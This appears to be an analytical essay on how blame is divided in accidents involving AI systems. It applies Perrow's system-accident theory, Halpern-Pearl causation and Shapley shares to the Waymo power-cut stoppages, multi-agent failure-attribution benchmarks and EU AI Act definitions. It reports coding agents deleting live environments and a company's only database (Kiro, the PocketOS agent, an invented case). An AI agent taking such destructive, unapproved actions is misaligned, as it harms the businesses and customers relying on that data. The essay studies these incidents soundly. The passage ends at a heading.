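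Perrow's classes shift in the same way. A steam generator is a unit to the power station but a whole system to the firm that makes it, so the same damage can be an incident for one and an accident for the other. If an analyst counts the relief valve and its light as one component, the four failures become three. Whether an interaction was anticipated depends on who counts as a designer. The operators didn't foresee this one, but an engineer at another utility did. In his short comment *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, Ladkin notes that Perrow's contrast with failures of individual parts holds only for "traditional" parts, since the interface can properly be a part too.

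The choice of list isn't arbitrary, however. Ladkin compares it to choosing two positive whole numbers that add up to 30. Anyone may choose 1 and 29 or 5 and 25, but adding either pair to 70 gives 100. Similarly, however the components are grouped, the relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a light wired to the valve itself would have shown this. The grouping also doesn't change who had read which memo. Before deciding on a list of components, an inquiry can establish the timing, the wiring, what people knew and what would have happened otherwise.

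### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the driving software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also presents the views of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

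| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down | Waymo |
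| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on unaided. Waymo also says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area, apparently because they counted stops as cars.

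If the components are individual cars and individual remote operators, it's hard to find one that failed. The cars waited as designed, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from the rate at which cars requested help. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose all 70 are available and each request takes 30 seconds. The team can then answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 a minute the queue stays manageable, but at 150 it grows by ten cars every minute, even though each operator and each car performs as before.

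Much of this fits Perrow's description. He warns that the environment can be a common source of failure for many components at once, and here one power cut led many cars to ask for help together. According to SFCTA, Waymo said this surge of requests also delayed answers in another subsystem, its hotline for first responders, who were calling because of the stalled cars. City dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

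How tightly coupled a system is depends on where its boundary is drawn. A stationary car and its passenger form a loosely coupled system, because the journey can usually wait. If the boundary also includes the street, where an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the system is tightly coupled because the ambulance can't wait.

It is still doubtful that this was a system accident in Perrow's sense. His definition requires several failures, and hardly any occurred inside Waymo's boundary apart from the power loss at Waymo's own facilities. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow concentrated on failures, although working components can also interact unsafely. Leveson built her own method to cover such interactions.

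The interaction was also foreseeable. Cities lose power, and Waymo already had a procedure for dark signals that had worked in smaller outages. SFMTA records an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

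Koopman's verdict fits a different list of components, in which the remote assistance service is a single component that failed at its job of answering promptly. Ladkin would also list the rule that made cars ask for confirmation. Waymo says it set that rule out of caution early in its deployment and is now adjusting it to the current fleet size. A list that includes the rule is probably the most useful, because Waymo wrote the rule and could have revised it as it added cars.

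### Whether Perrow is too pessimistic

Perrow thinks some tightly coupled, complex systems can do so much damage that society should abandon them. Dulac and colleagues agree with him about what makes systems dangerous but reject this conclusion. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

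Other remedies make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. They can also reduce harm without predicting its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

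The charge about redundancy isn't quite fair to Perrow's later work. *Accidents, Normal* lists redesign for simpler interactions and looser coupling as an alternative to abandonment, and cites air traffic control as an example of successful decoupling. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the drawbacks of redesign. Perrow sees no clear solution beyond massive, inefficient redesign, while Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Neither side shows how often companies accept these drawbacks.

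Waymo's repairs let the company mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the fleet's dependence on remote staff without adding a backup, much as Dulac and colleagues recommend. But a wrong mark could affect every car in the region at once, which is the kind of new connection that worries Perrow. The repairs also don't address other causes of congestion. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July.

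Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, objects that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined and that the theory covers very few accidents. Perrow concedes the second point, saying that component failure accidents are far more common. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. He would reply that the rare cases matter when a single accident could kill thousands. That justifies studying them, but because they are rare, an analyst should start by assuming a given accident is not one of them.

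The complaint about definitions is harder to answer, because Perrow treats complexity and coupling as matters of degree and places industries on a chart by judgement, without a measurement that another analyst could repeat. Researchers on "high reliability organisations", for example, cited aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents, which would count against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers are neither complex nor tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions. If experts can disagree this much about the same ships, the two terms are better used to prompt an investigator's questions than to classify accidents.

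### Whether "system accident" excuses everyone

Perrow writes that in a pure system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong", and he includes designers and managers as well as operators. His claim is about whether anyone deserves censure. Somebody may still have had the job of preventing the harm, and the law may still require somebody to pay for it, so a company could not rely on the quotation by itself as a defence.

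Perrow expected companies to avoid the label. In his 1981 article, he says that accepting it would amount to admitting both that they are liable and that another disaster is bound to come. Owners prefer to call an accident "unique", like an earthquake that nobody could reasonably have guarded against. Failing that, they call it discrete, as Babcock & Wilcox did. Waymo's description of the power cut as a "novel challenge" is closer to "unique". In Perrow's view, if accidents are inevitable in a system, responsibility moves up to the people who chose to build it and keep it running.

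The label could still work as an excuse for a company that admits accidents are inevitable but says its product is too valuable to give up. Perrow calls these "calculated risk" accidents and notes that liability is easy to assign when somebody has calculated the risk.

A company that wants to call an accident a "system accident" should therefore have to show that its designers did not foresee the interaction and could not reasonably have done so. The label can apply only once to a given interaction, because the interaction is known after the first accident. If a later power cut produces the same backlog of requests, Waymo could not justifiably call it a system accident.

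SFMTA considers preparing for the next emergency more important than "precise attribution" for this one. It asks the state to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet. This would assign responsibility for future emergencies without settling who was to blame in December. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address. KQED reported that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's programme manager for incident response took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". That statement seems to cover the slow hotline but not the rule that made the cars wait.

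## Calculating each component's share of the blame

The Waymo manager took "full responsibility", which implies that responsibility comes in amounts. Computer scientists and game theorists have proposed formulas for calculating those amounts. Even if no regulator adopts one, the formulas show exactly how a verdict changes when an analyst changes the list of components.

### A causal model of the deleted database

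A *causal model* is a set of variables and equations stating which factors determine which others. Take the invented company whose coding agent deleted the only copy of its customer records. A small causal model of that loss has four variables, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- D: the AI model issues the delete command.
- P: the agent's credentials permit the deletion.
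- N: the company has no separate backup.
- L: the company loses the records for good.

The equation is L = D ∧ P ∧ N, where ∧ means "and". L, D, P and N are *endogenous* variables, which are inside the causal model. *Exogenous* variables represent outside factors, such as the engineer's request and the managers' budget, that determine the values of D, P and N. A *context* is one setting of the exogenous variables. In the actual context, D, P and N are all 1, so L is 1.

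To find out what would have happened otherwise, the analyst makes an *intervention*, fixing one variable at a chosen value and recomputing the rest. P ← 0 means giving the agent credentials that can't delete the database, and L then becomes 0. D ← 0 and N ← 0 also make L 0. Each condition therefore passes the law's standard *but-for test*, which is met when the loss would not have happened without that condition.

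The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw wasn't a cause.

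Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, have published several definitions of an *actual cause* that deal with such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is a cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome, possibly while the analyst holds some other facts as they really were. In symbols, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ, in causal model M and context u, under three conditions:

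1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both things happened. (The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context.)
2. For some set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and some alternative value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W held at its actual values, changing X prevents the outcome.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. This keeps irrelevant details, such as Suzy sneezing as she throws, out of the cause.

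In the bottle example, Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it whichever facts the analyst holds fixed.

X can also be several variables, which matters when either of two factors would have been enough to produce the outcome. If lightning and an arsonist's match both hit a dry forest and either would have burned it down, removing just one would not have prevented the fire. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the pair is then the cause and each factor is *part of a cause*. Earlier versions also let the analyst imagine changes to the other facts, so under them the lightning and the match are separate causes.

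Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any such definition right, and judges them by their usefulness. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), the Halpern–Pearl definitions are by far the most influential, and dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. The choice of version doesn't matter for the deleted database, because all versions agree about but-for causes.

### Factors that the causal model omits

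Only an endogenous variable can be a cause under these definitions. Suppose the analyst takes the missing backup for granted and writes L = D ∧ P. The company is as careless as before, but its carelessness can no longer count as a cause. A system boundary has the same effect if the analyst models only what lies inside it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model, and that one event may cause another in one model but not in a closely related one.

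Adding a variable can also remove an event from the causes. Halpern returns to the fire that either the lightning or the match could have started, and adds a variable for "there was a match but no lightning". The fire now depends on the lightning or this new variable, and the outcome for every combination of lightning and match is the same as before. But the analyst can now hold fixed the fact that the match did not act alone. Removing the lightning then prevents the fire, while removing the match still changes nothing, so the lightning becomes the only cause and the match is no longer part of one.

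An incident form could accidentally put all the blame on one component. For example, an AI error and a human error might each be enough to cause an outage, while the form has a box for "human error without AI error" but none for the reverse. A causal model built from that form would make the AI error the sole cause.

Halpern considers this a strength, because the variables indicate what the analyst cares about. That's reasonable for a scientist choosing a question, but less so for a company reporting on its own accident. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the equations can describe objective features of the world. The two sides in a dispute could therefore test whether the credentials allowed the deletion, but they have no such test for deciding which variables to include.

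### Degrees of responsibility

A variable either is or isn't an actual cause of an outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a *degree of responsibility*, which is 0 for anything that isn't a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other variables that the analyst must change before the outcome depends on this one. The formula uses one of the earlier definitions of actual cause, which allow such changes.

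If Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters has degree 1. In the deleted database case, the loss already depends on each of the delete command, the credentials and the missing backup. Nothing else has to change first, so each has degree 1.

Those degrees add up to 3, so they can't be shares of a single whole. By this measure, the AI model is fully responsible for the loss, and so is the missing backup. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. She and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

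Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows who has the only live bullet. The one who has it bears responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the company's managers put the chance of losing the records at 1%, because they thought the hosting service kept separate copies, then going without a backup has a degree of blame of 0.01. If a trial recovery would have shown them that the chance was really 20%, a lawyer could argue that they should have run one and that the degree of blame is therefore 0.2. The measure doesn't consider intentions or what else a person could have done, so Chockler and Halpern don't offer it as a moral verdict.

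### Shapley shares

The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, does produce shares. Imagine the conditions for the loss arising one at a time in random order, and charge the whole loss to the condition that completes the set. A condition's share is the proportion of orders in which it gets the charge. For condition i among n conditions, this is

share of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

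The sum covers every set S of conditions that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of conditions in S. The value v(S) is 1 if the conditions in S produce the loss without the others, and 0 if they don't.

The delete command, the credentials and the missing backup can occur in six orders. Only the last one completes the set, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each has a 1/3 share of the blame.

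Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value as a way to distinguish cases that their measure of responsibility scores the same. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of responsibility of 1, though the second may reasonably feel less responsible. If only the winning voters are counted as players, the Shapley value gives the first voter a share of 1 and the second a share of 1/100.

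### Merging and splitting components

Suppose the company's incident report groups the credentials and the missing backup under one heading, "infrastructure". The loss then has two necessary conditions, and the AI model's share rises to 1/2. A more detailed report might split the missing backup into two conditions, since the company had made no copy of its own and the hosting service's automatic copies disappeared along with the database. Either copy would have saved the records, so the loss now has four necessary conditions and the AI model's share falls to 1/4.

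| Conditions on the list | AI model's degree of responsibility | AI model's Shapley share | Combined share of the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete command; infrastructure | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Delete command; credentials; missing backup | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Delete command; credentials; no company copy; automatic copies lost | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The events are identical in every row. The AI model's developer would prefer the longest list and the company the shortest. Even a neutral investigator could skew the result by knowing more about one side. An outsider can usually list a customer's settings one by one, but it's hard to divide a trained AI model into separate conditions, so detailed investigations would probably tend to lower the model's share of the blame. Ladkin's comparison with pairs of numbers that add up to 30 still holds for the facts of an accident, but an equal division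 of blame depends on how many items are listed.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that a Shapley share compares players within one causal model, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degree to be comparable across causal models. The degree stays at 1 in the table, but it isn't always so stable.

An insurer rejects a claim if either of two AI modules flags it as fraudulent, and both flag an honest claim. Correcting one module wouldn't have saved the claim unless the other had also been right, so k is 1 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the insurer's report lists the pair as one component, "the fraud screen", that component's degree is 1. A vendor that sells both modules can thus report a degree of 1/2 for each, rather than 1 for the pair, by listing them separately. Chockler and Halpern find that the degree also depends on the model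 in the bottle example, where Suzy's degree is 1/2 in a simple causal model and 1 in a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle.

If a tired clerk also has to confirm every flag and wrongly confirms this one, the clerk's degree of responsibility is 1 whether the modules are listed separately or merged. With the modules listed separately, the clerk completes the set in four of the six orders and has a Shapley share of 2/3, while each module has 1/6. With the modules merged, the clerk and the fraud screen have 1/2 each. A second faulty module therefore moves blame from the AI to the clerk if the analyst counts it separately. Merging the modules raises the AI's share because their redundancy no longer reduces it. In the database case, merging raised the AI's share by shortening the list of the company's failings.

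Chockler and Halpern also discuss giving causes different weights. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, and another dumps 100, the porch collapses, and it seems natural to hold the first person more responsible. In that case, the pounds dumped can serve as the weights. But a delete command and a missing backup have no common unit, so an analyst would have to invent one.

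Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law that a wrongdoer is no less responsible because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from whichever wrongdoer can pay. Where juries set percentages of fault, they use judgement rather than a formula.

### Whether any tool could have done the same

Amazon argued that the December outage could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. To assess this argument, it helps to ask separately whether the outage would have happened without Kiro's action and whether it would have happened with somebody else in Kiro's place.

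If Kiro had not deleted the environment and nobody had acted in its place, Cost Explorer would have kept running. The deletion was therefore a but-for cause of the outage, whatever other tools might have done.

If a person had done the repair, the outcome would have depended on the person. A careful engineer would probably have looked for a fix that left the service running. A hurried one who misunderstood the role's permissions in the same way might also have deleted the environment. A person surely *could* have caused the same outage, but to show that using Kiro made no difference, Amazon would have to show that a person *would* have caused it.

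Even then, the deletion would still be a cause. Suppose an engineer was about to type the same command when Kiro ran it. Kiro's command is then like Suzy's rock, and the analyst can hold fixed that the engineer never typed it. "Somebody else would have done it" is a poor defence against having caused something, though it may affect how much censure anyone deserves.

Comparing the agent with a human replacement matters more when deciding whether to give agents such jobs at all. That decision depends on how often people and agents break live services while doing comparable repairs, and a single outage isn't enough to estimate those rates.

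The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. Halpern's second condition requires only one alternative value that prevents the outcome. The choice of Kiro is therefore a cause of the outage if "who does the repair" can take the value "a careful engineer", but not if the only alternatives are tools that would also have deleted the environment. Halpern has a similar example in which company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kg, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100 kg.

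### What counts as normal

One way to choose between comparisons is to require that they be reasonably normal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) says it is well known that people's causal judgements depend on what is normal or typical. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has lost his nerve and added no poison. The older definitions count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern and Hitchcock rule this out by requiring the imagined world to be at least as normal as the actual one, and a world where the assassin poisons the coffee is less normal.

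This requirement can support either verdict on the December outage. If the norm is that nobody deletes a live service to repair it, then a world in which Kiro repairs the service without deleting it is more normal than what happened, so the deletion counts as a cause. But if deleting and recreating an environment is routine, and access controls exist to stop it where it would do harm, then a world in which Kiro doesn't delete the environment is less normal than what happened, and the deletion doesn't count as a cause. The role with unintended permissions still does, because it was abnormal on anyone's view. This second result is close to Amazon's verdict of user error.

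Much of the disagreement is about what standard to hold a coding agent to. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, which suggests that Amazon itself didn't regard an unreviewed deletion as routine.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and for AI agents the two may differ. If agents often deleted live services, a standard based on frequency would make each new deletion more normal, and so easier to leave off the list of causes. A standard based on what a competent engineer should do avoids this problem, but someone has to write it down before the accident. Normality also doesn't resolve every difficult case. Halpern cites an objection by Schumacher, whose example has an implausible verdict that depends on a contingency more normal than what happened, so the normality requirement doesn't rule it out.

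### Finding the agent that failed

Developers routinely have to attribute failures in *multi-agent systems*, where several AI agents with different jobs work on one task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems and turned them into 184 test cases, a dataset they named Who&When. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for a particular question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team with agents that browse the web, read files and direct the others.

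Each log in the dataset is labeled with one agent and one step. Zhang and colleagues write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. They imagine replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one and adjusting the later steps to be correct too. If the new run succeeds, the pair (i, t) is a *decisive error*. When a run has several decisive errors, the label is the earliest one.

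This counterfactual replaces the component with a careful substitute. Taken literally, it tends to select the first mistake in the log, because a run in which everything from that point on is correct should nearly always succeed. In practice, the annotators looked for the most severe mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and discussed those until they agreed.

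Zhang and colleagues then asked AI models to find the labelled agent and step. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it saw the whole log at once. The best method for finding the step, which showed the log one step at a time, was right in 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar gap on the hand-built system, where GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. It concludes that this kind of AI judge often blames "the right agent for the wrong reason".

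Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures by type instead of identifying the component at fault. Their taxonomy has 14 types in three groups, which cover system design, coordination between agents and checking of results. They applied it to 1,642 runs. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and an AI annotator reached 0.77. People may find it easier to agree on the type of failure than on which component was at fault.

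Cemri and colleagues traced many failures to the design of the system. When they changed workflows but kept the same AI model, success rose by up to 15.6%. Testing a change this way gives better evidence than an annotator's opinion about what the change would do. The result shows that the workflow was among the causes, but it doesn't rule out the AI model as another, since a better model might have worked well with the old workflow.

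### The best results of 2026

Newer AI models do much better on Who&When. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines Anthropic's Opus 5 with a graph of influences within the run. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several leading models directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

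| Method | Source | Agent, algorithm-built | Step, algorithm-built | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Zhang and colleagues | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, best prompting method for each column | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1 | 16.6 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs | *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
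| Opus 5, prompted directly | Zheng and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.8, prompted directly | Zheng and colleagues | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |

The hand-built column is less certain. Zheng and colleagues' percentages there are all multiples of 1/28, which implies a test on 28 logs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 is one log. In the influence-graph paper, Opus 5 with ordinary step-by-step prompting identified only 58.6% of agents and 25.9% of steps correctly. Two specialised methods, *ReCast* (2026) and *FALAT* (2026), fall in the same range for steps, at 33.3% and 29.1%. The best systems thus find the labelled step in about half of the short runs and roughly a third of the long ones.

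Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activations of small open models. A simple classifier that read Qwen 7B's activations found the right step in 47.6% of algorithm-built runs, while the model named it at most 14.3% of the time when asked. They conclude that models encode information about failures that doesn't appear in their answers. But part of the gap may arise because the classifier was trained on the labels and could have learned where the labelled step typically sits in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies that position as the main confound in these tests.

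### What the tests assume about the components

A low score can also mean that the label is doubtful. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% were marked by only one. The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

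AI models did far better than chance when ranked against all three experts' answers. In and colleagues conclude that earlier low scores came largely from the single-answer format. That goes a bit far, since a test that accepts several answers is also easier, but the disagreement among their experts is hard to dismiss. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids the labelling problem by inserting a known error into each of 12,326 runs. The drawback is that every failure then begins with an error somebody chose. The paper also describes a dataset in which annotators found 841 errors in 148 ordinary runs, almost six per run.

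Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for deciding which agent to blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses the error. Correcting either agent's mistake would have saved the run, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is to blame because it acted first. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the run was still recoverable until the check failed.

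Their annotators agreed fairly well under this rule, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.72 for the culprit and 0.64 for the step. When the AI judges were given each agent's inputs and the system's configuration as well as the outputs, they found 65.9% of culprits and 30.3% of steps, compared with 54% and 17% from outputs alone. The researchers estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from a log of outputs.

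Both benchmarks assume that exactly one part from a list acts at each step, and that exactly one of the listed parts is the culprit. Chen and colleagues call these parts functional components, and count a single agent's planning module as one. The number of parts also affects the score, since naming the right agent is easier in a team of three than in a team of six.

A permission setting, a missing backup, or a manager who set a target for AI use can't be labeled as the cause of a failure in Who&When, because none of them is a turn in the log. If the dataset included a log of the December outage, the answer could be a step by Kiro but not the role that gave Kiro its access.

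## Where the AI model ends and the rest of the product begins

Researchers who test failure attribution can choose their own list of components, but companies subject to the EU AI Act have less freedom. The Act gives one set of duties to providers of AI models and another to those who provide or deploy AI systems. A firm that builds an app on someone else's model therefore needs to know whether rewriting a prompt or adding a filter changes the model or the system.

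### How the definitions developed

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition describes what the system does but doesn't specify which parts belong to it.

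The Act is vaguer about models. It defines a *general-purpose AI model*, roughly as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not define "AI model", the term that definition depends on. An explanatory recital adds only that models are essential components of AI systems and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of this gap in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of those 43 described a model only by its relation to a system. Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, which borrowed its scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter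 Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

In the textbook account, an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents also have a model, which is knowledge of how the world works. It lets them predict things they can't observe, such as food decaying in a closed fridge. This kind of model predicts what an action would do, and another part of the agent chooses the action. People now also use the word "model" for a large language model, which often chooses the action itself.

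The OECD adopted this change in its definitions in three stages. In 2019 it distinguished an "operational logic", which turned inputs into outputs, from a model, which represented the environment. In 2022 it merged the two for simplicity. The new diagram showed "AI model" in place of the operational logic, but the text still described a representation. By 2024 the OECD had widened the term again to cover systems that have no model of the world, and Sun and colleagues found five different meanings of it in a single document.

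They object in particular to the OECD's 2022 statement that a model interacts with its environment. In a game-playing system, the model produces probabilities for the possible moves and the rest of the system makes the move. On this view, the capacity to act belongs to the system.

The OECD acknowledged in 2024 that people interpret "model" differently, and it deliberately kept liability out of its definition of an AI system. That seems reasonable for a non-binding document. The difficulty arose when legislators used the same vocabulary to assign duties, so the criticism probably applies more to them than to the OECD.

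### Prompts, retrieval, adapters and filters

For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues count only the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and everything added to them as part of the system. They developed this definition by going through each part of a language model product. Applied literally, this definition sorts four common parts as follows.

| Part | What it does | Side of the line | Complication |
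|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions with every request | System | A prompt can change behaviour as much as further training can |
| Retrieval | Finds documents and adds them to the model's input | System | A wrong answer may accurately repeat a wrong document |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adds a small set of trained parameters that adjust the original ones | Model | A different company may have trained it |
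| Filter | Blocks or flags certain inputs or outputs | System | The filter may itself be a trained model |

The adapter is the hardest of these to classify sensibly. Suppose two companies give their chatbots the same reckless persona, one by training an adapter and the other by writing a long system prompt. Their customers see the same behaviour, but only the first company has changed the model. If duties follow the definition strictly, the two companies could have different obligations for the same product.

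The phrase "the model failed" is ambiguous when a product's filter is also a model. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and a second neural network fails to block it, both models have made an error, and anyone writing an incident report would have to specify which one they mean.

Even so, the proposed line improves on the OECD's, because an engineer can usually establish whether training determined a given part of the product. But drawing the line doesn't by itself identify the cause of a failure. A bad answer could come from a model that failed to follow a good prompt or one that followed a bad prompt, and someone has to read the prompt to tell which.

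### AlienChat and two disputes about data

A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the obscene output.

The model's training was also a cause, since the model must have been able to write the material. But the court was deciding who was responsible, and the important fact was that the developers' own components had drawn the material out. The same reasoning would not protect a model's developer if an app sent ordinary prompts and the model produced obscene text anyway.

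Sun and colleagues also discuss Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on as many as three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its algorithm was separate from its database of *embeddings* (numerical descriptions of faces), and that the algorithm was therefore a neutral tool. Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Those outcomes depended mainly on differences in privacy law, so they aren't good evidence that the argument about components worked anywhere.

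In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The authority could block the service, but the disclosures may have left the disputed data in the model's parameters.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent erased the database of a company called PocketOS. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used one of Anthropic's Claude models. It reached the data through Railway, which hosted the database. Four companies had some part in the deletion.

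The model generated text that called for deleting the database. A model with no tools can only propose a command, so if the capacity to act belongs to the system, "Claude deleted the database" is shorthand for saying that the system did.

Cursor supplied the harness, which turned the proposal into an action. Cursor's approval settings matter for the same reason Kiro's did in the Cost Explorer outage.

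Railway's interface accepted the request. It is hard to call Railway part of the AI system, because it provided what the system acted on. Still, a hosting firm can delay a deletion, ask for confirmation or keep a copy for a few days, whether the request comes from an agent or a person.

PocketOS was a customer of the other firms. As in the invented database case, the questions for PocketOS are who gave the agent its access and whether a copy existed that the agent could not reach.

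One press report wrongly named Anthropic as the operator of Cursor. The mistake affects blame because it attributes the whole harness to the model developer. A reader who learned that nobody had approved the command would conclude that Anthropic had failed to ask for approval, when the approval step was part of another company's product.

### The AI Security Institute's test

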